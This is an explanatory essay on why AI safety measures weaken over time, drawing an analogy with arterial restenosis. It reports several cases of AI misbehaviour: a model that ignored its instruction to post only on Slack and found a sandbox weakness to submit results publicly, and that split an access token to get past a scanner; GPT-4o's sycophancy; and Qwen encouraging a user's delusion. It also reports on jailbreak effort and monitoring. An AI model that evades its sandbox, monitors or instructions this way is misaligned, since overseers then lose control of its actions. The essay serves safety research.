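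Dark Experience Replay performed best of these across three tasks and three families of models. It stores harmful requests together with the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next word. During fine-tuning, the training algorithm reduces both the error on the new task and the squared difference between the model's current scores and the stored ones. The method protected safety even when the new data contained some harmful examples. It depends on a company running the fine-tuning for its customers and choosing to include the stored examples.

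### Training that leaves safety mostly intact

Some kinds of further training do much less harm. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems. The model produces many attempts, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. Across five sets of harmful requests, models trained this way stayed as safe as before or became safer.

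Cho and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a model can take several approaches to a request, each with a fixed chance of success and degree of safety. The training boosts the approaches that succeed, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The change in average safety is at most the covariance between an approach's safety and its boost, divided by the average boost. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. The result therefore depends on whether the reward favours unsafe approaches, which the theory cannot predict. Three of the six models trained this way also started from base versions without instruction training, so they may have had little safety training to lose.

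The strongest contrary evidence concerns agents, which are models that use tools such as email or databases to carry out a task in several steps. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that most of the agents' safety survived later training, although he had expected to confirm that it erodes. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but does not give the new dose. A safe agent checks the records or asks the user instead of guessing. Another model rates each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

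Plaut tested four models, each with 7 to 14 billion published weights. Their developers had already trained them for safety, but they averaged only about 1.4 to 1.7 for safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity. This left little safe behaviour to erode, so Plaut trained them for safety himself before training them for helpfulness. In each round, he used pairs of recorded attempts to train the model to prefer the higher-rated one. He trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, using three different splits. One judge rated the training data and another scored the results.

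He measured persistence by comparing three trained versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

A persistence of 0% means that helpfulness training reversed the whole gain, and 100% means that it reversed none of it. The table gives results for two limits on how far each round could move the model.

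| | Looser limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

The value above 100% is probably noise. Even the lowest, 64%, is better than the 53% that an artery keeps with a loss index of 0.47, but the two percentages have different baselines. One minus the loss index is

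(width at follow-up − width before) ÷ (width just after − width before),

so it compares an artery with its own state before treatment. Plaut compares each model with a control that had only the helpfulness training. He chose this baseline because a released model's safety score reflects its developer's decisions, while the control shows the furthest that the second round could have moved the model.

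The choice of formula affects the result. Suppose a model scores 1.5 before safety training, 2.5 after it, and 2.3 after further helpfulness training, while a control with only helpfulness training scores 1.3. Plaut's formula gives (2.3 − 1.3) ÷ (2.5 − 1.3), or 83%. The artery formula gives (2.3 − 1.5) ÷ (2.5 − 1.5), or 80%. If the control had scored 0.5, Plaut's figure would have been 90% for the same loss. The two formulas agree only when helpfulness training alone leaves safety unchanged. Plaut's formula better measures what the safety training still contributes, while the artery formula better measures how much a user has lost.

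When Plaut reversed the order and put safety training second, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived with the looser limit and 4% with the tighter one. Safety training thus erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain, while its own effects largely survived later helpfulness training. The helpfulness training may have been too weak to change much, which would explain both results. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out.

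His results contradict Guo's less directly than they appear to when only the percentages are compared. Plaut measured careful conduct on mostly legitimate tasks, while Guo and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests. He also used LoRA throughout, which prevented most of the early collapse in Guo's experiments. Finally, helpfulness and safety ratings were almost uncorrelated in his training data, so the second round did not systematically reward unsafe behaviour. That is close to the condition under which Cho and colleagues predict no loss. Across all of Plaut's trained models, however, the safer ones were consistently less helpful, and even training for both at once produced no model that excelled at both.

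### Safety data earlier in training

If pretraining pulls a model back towards unsafe behaviour, making the pretraining data safer should weaken the pull. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether the timing of such a change matters. They rewrote harmful texts to explain the danger, and turned the worst into examples of refusal. They then pretrained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In three runs, they added the rewritten material from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Before that point, and throughout a fourth run, the model trained only on text that was already safe.

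All the models later had the same ordinary safety training and a round of fine-tuning on harmless maths problems. Before the fine-tuning, the safest models were those that had seen the rewritten material from 20% or 60% onwards. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe at that stage, perhaps because it had never learned what makes a request harmful. With the usual way of generating text, the models that had seen the rewritten material from the start or from 20% onwards withstood the maths training best, so starting at 20% worked well at both stages.

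An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because the model with the most safety material was not the safest before fine-tuning. The study supports building safety into pretraining, but it covers one small model and one kind of later training.

### How far the comparison with recoil goes

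Recoil and elasticity match best in direction: the artery springs back towards its old width, and Bach's fine-tuned models moved back towards their pretrained behaviour. But an artery recoils once the balloon is deflated, while a model's weights change only when someone trains them. Even then, the model may lose anywhere from almost none to most of its refusals, depending on the data and the training technique. Exposure should therefore be measured by the amount and kind of later training. A check every six months would be too frequent for a model nobody retrains and too late for one that a customer fine-tunes tomorrow.

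The end state also differs. A recoiled artery needs another full stretching, but Guo's models kept most of what they needed for refusal and recovered after ten examples. If elasticity alone had returned them to their pretrained state, they should have needed far more.

A stent holds the artery wall in place against the force that would narrow it, and replaying safety examples similarly preserves a model's safe behaviour while further training changes its weights. Both remedies address the cause and work in tests. A stent stays in the artery regardless of who treats the patient next, but anyone who downloads a model can train it without the safety examples.

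### From one version to the next

Updates by the developer are harder to interpret, because outsiders rarely know what changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI later explained that new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the influence that had kept flattery in check. These signals can explain the loss without any pull back toward the model's pretrained behavior. OpenAI could also restore the previous version of the model, which is not possible with an artery.

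*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of models from four developers. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, half text alone and half text with an image. The researchers gave all eight models the same prompts, and human raters judged the answers. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

| Older model | Newer model | Older | Newer |
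|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The two safest families became less safe on this test, and the other two improved slightly. The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. The success rate of attacks with images rose from 9% against GPT-4o to 27% against GPT-5, while the rate for text alone fell from 30% to 26%, so a developer who tested only text would have recorded an improvement.

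The size of these changes is uncertain. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, and the second group may have been stricter. Strictness alone would have raised all four rates, but two fell. The paper also gives conflicting, lower figures for the older GPT and Claude models, which would make the increases larger. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, which could reflect a deliberate effort to make them more helpful as easily as an accidental loss of safety.

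A successor may not share any weights with the model it replaces. Comparing the two is then more like comparing two stent designs than re-examining the same stent a year later, and a higher failure rate does not mean that the safety training wore off. But a customer whose software switches automatically to the new version will still find that a safeguard works less well than it did last month, even though the customer has changed nothing.

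### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents improve themselves by editing the programs through which they act, while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied whether safety survives many rounds of such editing. They started with correct programs that checked permission before every protected action, and had language models rewrite them to run more efficiently.

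One shortcut was to store the result of a permission check and reuse it until the user's access token changed. The optimized program passed every test. The researchers then introduced a new rule that let someone further up withdraw permission without changing the token. The original program still worked because it checked permission each time, but the optimized one kept acting after permission was withdrawn.

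The new rule exposed the weakness, but how long the failure lasted depended on how the system chose among its programs. In 22 of 48 editing histories, the system kept an unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing, even though its archive contained a correct one. It ranked programs by their old test scores, and the unsafe program had scored well before the rule changed. When the researchers chose from the same archives by current test results, all 48 selected programs passed, but six still acted without permission in separate tests that combined events in new ways.

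Unsafe programs also stayed in use when the rules were unchanged. One common rule kept the current program running when it and all the proposed replacements failed the tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editors, this happened in a total of 14 cases. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the failed program never did.

The starting point for the next edit also mattered. Zhang and colleagues had three other models try to repair 42 failed programs over six rounds. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed code, compared with only one when they worked from the original code.

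In a larger set of trials, systems that tested every candidate in full, or that fell back on an older program only after that program had passed the current tests, ended with fully correct programs. They still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. For a program that runs only a few times, testing can cost more than the shortcut saves.

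## Unchanged safeguards under changed use

A safeguard can also fail more often even if nobody changes it. The model's weights and the filters' settings stay the same, but people start using the system in ways the safeguard never handled well. A developer who tracks only the overall failure rate will see it rise and may wrongly conclude that the safeguard itself has weakened.

### The arithmetic of a changing mix

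The overall failure rate is a weighted average. For each kind of use, multiply its share of all use by the rate at which the safeguard fails there, and add up the results:

overall failure rate = (share of use A × failure rate in A) + (share of use B × failure rate in B) + …

The failure rates in this example come from Anthropic, which tested in late 2025 how its Claude models respond to people who bring up suicide or self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to respond appropriately to 1.4% of single messages that involved a clear risk, and in 14% of scenarios that ran over several messages. The table assumes that 5% of such conversations run over several messages at first, and 20% a year later.

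| | Failure rate | Share at first | Contribution at first | Share later | Contribution later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 1.4% | 95% | 1.33% | 80% | 1.12% |
| Several messages | 14% | 5% | 0.70% | 20% | 2.80% |
| All conversations | | 100% | 2.03% | 100% | 3.92% |

The overall failure rate nearly doubles, although the model handles each kind of conversation as well as before. The shares of each kind are invented, and the failure rates come from constructed tests, not ordinary traffic. The two tests also grade different things. The longer test checks, for instance, whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing, so stricter marking may explain part of the gap.

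A changing mix can also hide an improvement. The older Claude Opus 4.1 failed on 2.8% of the single messages and in 44% of the longer scenarios, which gives an overall rate of 4.86% when longer conversations make up 5% of use. Suppose Anthropic replaced it with Opus 4.5 while that share grew to about 27%. The overall rate would stay about the same, even though the new model is much safer in both kinds of conversation. Recalculating the later rate with the earlier shares gives 2.03%, and the difference from 4.86% is the improvement in the model itself.

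None of this applies if the safeguard has changed without notice, and people who use a company-hosted model can't rule that out. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked five systems and found that refusal rates changed in four of them. GPT-4.1's refusals on topics related to Israel rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI was testing policy changes on individual models. Only OpenAI's separate moderation filter gave constant results between announced updates.

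### What people bring to a chatbot

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that as more people adopted ChatGPT, they began to ask it for life advice, coaching and emotional support as well as help with search, coding and writing. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common the most worrying conversations were.

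| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A share of 0.15% means 1,500 of every million weekly users. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The figure for users with suicidal plans counts only explicit statements, while the figure for messages also counts hints. The figures describe a single period, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a good deal as its methods improve and as people's behavior changes. A later estimate of 0.3% therefore would not prove that twice as many users were in distress.

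Shares this small almost disappear in an overall average. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards 91% of the time. If it also failed on 9% of such messages in everyday use, which is probably too pessimistic, those failures would add 0.0045 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the number of such messages doubled, the number of dangerous replies would double too, but the average would rise by only another 0.0045 points, which nobody would notice. The average also gives a bad reply to a suicidal person no more weight than a bad reply about a recipe. Developers therefore need a separate failure rate for each serious kind of use. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before a release.

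A new model can change the mix of tasks, because people give a more capable system longer and harder work. Anthropic sampled conversations with its coding agent, Claude Code, from a period in April and May 2026 that included a model release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could therefore compare use before and after the release.

Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated the model's failure rate from recent conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It removed the last reply from each conversation, had GPT-5.5 write a new one, and checked the result automatically. The mix of conversations is realistic, but it reflects how people used the old model. The earlier replies also come from the old model, so the method can't detect cases where GPT-5.5's own earlier replies would have made a conversation dangerous. OpenAI notes in its safety report on GPT-5.1 that measurements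 after release can pick up changes in how people behave.

### Long conversations

Each time someone sends a chatbot a message, the model receives the conversation so far and generates the next reply. By the fiftieth message, the input may be a hundred times longer than it was at the start, and a developer who tested only short conversations knows little about how the model will respond.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement came shortly after Maria and Matt Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death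 Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025), the parents allege that ChatGPT, which he had been using for months, assisted in his suicide.

A conversation does not change the model's weights, although the word "degrade" suggests lasting damage. Opening a new chat restores the model's original behaviour. This creates a different gap, because a person might reveal a suicidal plan in one chat and ask a seemingly harmless question about it in the next, where the model has no record of the plan.

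OpenAI first worked on single conversations. In October 2025 it used real conversations to assemble long ones that were especially likely to go wrong, and it reports that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. That figure depends on how OpenAI separates good replies from bad ones. When it asked clinicians to rate replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

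OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a way to carry safety context from one chat to another. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a separate model writes a short factual note called a safety summary. ChatGPT can use this note in later conversations for a limited time, and only when a serious safety concern makes it relevant. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in the same conversation. The table gives the reported improvement in the rate of safe responses on tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult.

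| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before and after the update, but the percentage improvements limit how high the earlier rates could have been. A rate can't exceed 100%, so one that improved by half cannot have started above 67%. In long conversations about suicide, the model therefore gave the intended response in at most two-thirds of these hard cases before the update. By the same reasoning, the earlier rate for harm to others across several conversations was at most 66%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these limits would be lower.

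The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT too cautious with someone who is in no danger. In ordinary chats, however, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

Later tests suggest that reliability in long conversations is easy to lose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results from simulated conversations about self-harm, in which another model plays a difficult user and reacts to each reply. The middle column of the table below gives the share of all replies that complied with OpenAI's policies. The last column gives the result of a standard test on the same subject, which judges only the final reply in a fixed conversation.

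| Model | Simulated conversations | Standard test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 93.4% |

Between June and August, the share of replies that broke the rules in simulated conversations rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, while scores on the standard test barely changed. The model had changed, not the way people used it, but a developer with only the standard test would have missed the increase. The effect on a whole conversation is larger. If violations occurred at random, about 71% of ten-reply conversations would contain none with the June model, compared with 35% with the August one. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures too low.

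OpenAI did not see more bad replies when it tried the August model with real users, and it planned to investigate the discrepancy with its simulations. The simulated users may be more difficult than real ones. Dangerous conversations are also so rare that a live trial could easily miss a modest increase. OpenAI still included the simulations in its release tests in October, when it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

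### Why the model's character shifts

Developers train a chatbot to behave like a particular character, that of a helpful and harmless assistant. Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the character that its training or instructions have given it. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself.

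One proposed cause is attention decay. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. As a conversation grows, the later text draws attention away from the instructions at the start, and they have less influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes this explanation and several later studies in which models followed their instructions less well as conversations went on.

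In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the drift inside three models with published weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the normal assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it measures how much the model is behaving like the assistant.

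They next had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 rounds, 100 for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant's usual position when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, a simulated user grew convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality."

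The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. This is evidence against gradual wear, although the earlier conversation also influences what the user writes. In another example, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal financial information. It had consistently answered earlier harmful requests, but after a series of practical questions brought it back to the assistant's usual position, it refused the next one in half of the researchers' attempts.

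The remedy they tried, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

new activations = old activations + (minimum − position) × axis, if the position is below the minimum.

If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the software adds two units of the axis, but if the position is already 6, it changes nothing. The researchers did this in several layers at once, with the minimum near the assistant's typical position. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that push a model into a harmful role, without lowering the model's scores on four tests of ability. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion. The tests used simulated users and mid-sized models that did not reason at length before answering, so the results may not carry over to the leading systems.

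Drift can also make a model safer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters to seven models and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. They inserted the same test questions, some of them harmful, at ten points. At first, the models with characters answered more harmful questions than the same models without them. As the conversations went on, the models with characters gradually lost them, behaved more like the ordinary assistant and refused more of the harmful questions. In conversations about the characters themselves, they also refused more harmless questions.

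The two studies are consistent if a long conversation weakens any behaviour that its content does not support. Users in the second study asked for travel plans and recipes or interviewed the character, and these exchanges did not resemble the emotional conversations that caused drift in the first. The second study still suggests a problem for companies that put their safeguards in written instructions. A school might tell a model to ask pupils questions and never give them the answers. Over a long lesson, the model could return to its default behaviour and start giving answers, even with its safety training intact.

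Other results also suggest that conversation length is not a cause in itself. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that one model became less accurate in longer conversations when they contained misleading material, while another became more accurate in every condition. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations of only two to five rounds in which the first reply met its requirements and a later one did not. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety declined when users kept pursuing a harmful goal, but it does not attribute the decline to length alone.

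The conversations of more than 100 rounds were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Such long conversations are rare, so for most people the topic of a conversation probably matters more than its length. A developer who measures only the share of long conversations could miss a growing number of short, emotional ones.

### Tasks that run for hours or days

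An agent can take thousands of actions in a single task, and the risk grows with each one, as it does with repeated attempts to get past a filter. If each action independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and getting through, at least one would do so in about 0.2% of tasks with 20 actions and 39% of tasks with 5,000.

Real agents can react to an obstacle by trying something else, so they do not act at random. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which staff were using internally under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which OpenAI runs them, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

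In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's rules called for results to be submitted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on this step.

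The sandbox presumably had that weakness before, but no model had searched long enough to find it. In the formula, the failure rate against an hour of persistent searching was already high, but the share of such use was close to zero. The low overall failure rate with earlier models was therefore little evidence of how strong the sandbox was.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two parts, disguised them, and had its program rejoin them while running. The scanner searched the text for a complete token, so it didn't detect the parts. According to OpenAI, the model wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

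A check on single actions tests whether each step is allowed. Writing half of a string to a file is harmless, and so is joining two strings. The purpose of the steps is clear only from the whole sequence. Chu (2026) likewise observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that authorized actions can combine to cause harm. None of the benchmarks in that survey tested threats that build up over several sessions.

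OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, as they do in long conversations, and trained this model to retain them. The main new safeguard was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the first several weeks.

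The replays are modest evidence, because a model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour and OpenAI could not recreate every environment exactly. The monitor also interrupts legitimate work, and its first version was deliberately cautious. But the monitor addresses the cause of the failure, as does OpenAI's conclusion that test tasks should last as long as the tasks people assign.

### Filters and changing language

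A filter can lose accuracy as people's topics and vocabulary change. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They trained it on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017.

They measured how much the language had changed overall by comparing how often short sequences of letters appeared in the two periods. On a scale from 0, for identical frequencies, to 1, for no overlap, the result was 0.08, far below the 0.30 that would have raised an alarm. Yet the share of comments that attacked people for their identity, such as religion or ethnicity, had risen by 3.3 percentage points. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.2 points, to 7.7%.

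The problem didn't show up in the classifier's own output either, since the average probability of toxicity it assigned to comments barely changed. Toxic comments get past the classifier when they receive low probabilities, so an increase in missed comments need not raise the average.

The classifier could have missed more comments because the mix of comments changed. If identity attacks were always harder to catch, a larger share of them would lead to more misses, even if the classifier handled each kind of comment as well as before. It still caught 84.5% of the toxic comments from 2017, just below the minimum of 85% that the researchers had aimed for when they set it up.

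The alarm levels are also open to some doubt, because the researchers chose them. In a second experiment, they tested a classifier on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. Missed comments rose by 13 points, but the overall measure reached only 0.28, below the alarm level of 0.30, which was evidently too lenient. A lower level would have caught this change, but catching the first change would have required a level below 0.08, which might also trigger alarms for harmless changes of subject.

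Training on 800 recent comments helped in both experiments. When Xin and colleagues chose comments that the classifier was likely to get wrong, it then caught 87.8% of the toxic comments from 2017 and 85.2% of those in DynaHate, up from 71.1%. It still misjudged about 40% of all DynaHate comments, many of them harmless. The researchers report that choosing comments at random worked less well, but their figures conflict. They say that the classifier then caught 85.0% of the toxic comments from 2017, but also that the toxic comments it missed made up 5.0% of the whole sample. Their other results imply that half of the sample was toxic, which would mean it caught 90%, so it is unclear which way of choosing comments works better.

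Other classifiers have lost much more. Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, applied unchanged sentiment classifiers to social media posts. The largest drops in accuracy were 23.4% during the COVID-19 pandemic and 15.6% in the week of the 2020 US election. These drops show that a news event can suddenly reduce a classifier's accuracy at any point in its use.

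*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen question that drew engagement above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 52 weeks the score fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, but retraining every three months restored most of the accuracy. A score below 0.5 suggests that some features that used to predict engagement had come to predict the opposite.

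A safety filter could face a similar reversal if a harmless word became a coded insult. The filter would give the same output for the same comment, but the correct output would have changed. The filter would still pass its original test because the test's answers would also be out of date.

### The nearest counterparts in the arteries

Restenosis is a poor match for these failures, because the safeguards would give the same result if someone repeated the original test. A safeguard that still works on the old inputs has not decayed, provided the right answers have not changed.

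Off-label use of stents and disease in other arteries are closer matches. A patient can return with chest pain from disease in another artery even though the stent still works. Similarly, a model can keep refusing to help with weapons while it harms people in emotional conversations that its developer never tested.

Exercise is a simpler analogy for long tasks and conversations. A moderately narrowed artery may carry enough blood at rest but too little when the patient climbs stairs, even though its width is the same. A measurement at rest can therefore be as misleading as a test of single messages. The patient's pain usually fades with rest, just as a new chat restores the model's original behaviour.

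More of the same safety training can restore refusals that fine-tuning has removed, but it does little for a model that has lost none of them, just as repeating angioplasty at the treated site does not open a narrowing elsewhere. OpenAI's safety summaries and its monitor for long tasks instead extend protection to uses that the earlier safeguards did not cover. The company built the monitor only after the model had bypassed the existing controls.

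## Failures that the safeguard itself provokes

Neointimal hyperplasia, the growth of new tissue in a treated artery, is a reaction to the repair itself. Any reaction to an AI safeguard has to come from people, other software or the next round of training. The people the safeguard stops have the clearest reason to react.

### A filter retrained within a day

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail model for its customers' chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates the guardrail when something harmful gets past it. From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threat scenarios. Some were new ways of disguising a harmful request, and others were harmful subjects that the guardrail had never learned. An automated system closed 14 of them in 16 to 24 hours each, while staff doing the same work by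 hand had needed 40 to 90 hours.

Staff first confirm the failure and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours. Over the next three hours, the system checks the labels and selects the examples that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easier ones. Training takes six more hours and starts from the original base model each time, using the examples kept from every earlier round. Two of the six rounds described in detail needed an extra training stage of about eight hours.

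The table shows the results of those six rounds. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

| New threat, in order | Original filter | Just before its own round | Just after | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| False territorial claims | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
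| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Second disguise | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Third disguise | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

Each repair held through the later rounds but gave little protection against later threats. For the last five threats, earlier rounds had raised the score by about 7 points on average, while the threat's own round added about 36. The lasting scores also come from fixed test sets, so they show that the filter still recognizes the recorded examples, but not whether people have since changed their approach.

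Sangfor measured its own product, and several of the researchers work there. A scenario counted as closed when the new filter scored at least 95 on it and lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The final filter scored 94, 97 and 92 on tests built from three published attacks that the training had not used, which provides a partial outside check. The claim that retraining takes "roughly a fifth of the time" is true only in comparison with the slowest manual work. Across the reported ranges, retraining takes between 18% and 60% as long as manual work. The reported times also start after staff have noticed the threat, so they leave out the days or weeks in which the filter may have been letting it through.

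The deployment is weaker evidence that the filter provoked new attacks. Three of the six threats were subjects it had never covered, which makes them cases of distribution shift. Staff collected the new disguises from customers, their own exercises, research papers and security forums, so many of the people who invented them may never have encountered Sangfor's filter. The system could not fix its failures in one scenario because the models that write the training examples are weak in the language involved.

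### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

Safeguards at some companies have become much harder to defeat, which would not happen if opponents simply outpaced developers. Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of prohibited request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system and more than seven hours to defeat the second. They eventually succeeded against every system they tested.

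Ten minutes were enough for the first system because its weakness was already public. For the second, the experts had to develop a new method, which took seven hours. The two figures therefore measure different kinds of work, and the gap would shrink if someone published the new method. Divided among a hundred people who used it, the seven hours would come to about four minutes each, plus the time to apply it. The developer can restore the gap by fixing the weakness if someone reports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

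Progress is also uneven within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a jailbreak took about five hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models are not reliably harder to defeat, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in AISI's comparison. AISI attributes most of the differences to the effort companies put into their defences.

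More recently, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, built a program that combines known methods into new attacks and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on it to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,000. Some of the methods that worked on the weaker models came from public forums and code collections.

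OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a different result for the same GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI worked to fix each one before release. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The experts had help that real attackers would not have, including the exact wording of the rules and a live view of how the filters classified each attempt. FAR.AI's program, by contrast, mostly measures resistance to known methods. The two results are compatible if GPT-5.6 Sol resists known attacks well but is vulnerable to skilled people who can learn from each failure. FAR.AI's findings support this explanation, because expertise increased the number of successful methods about tenfold for some models.

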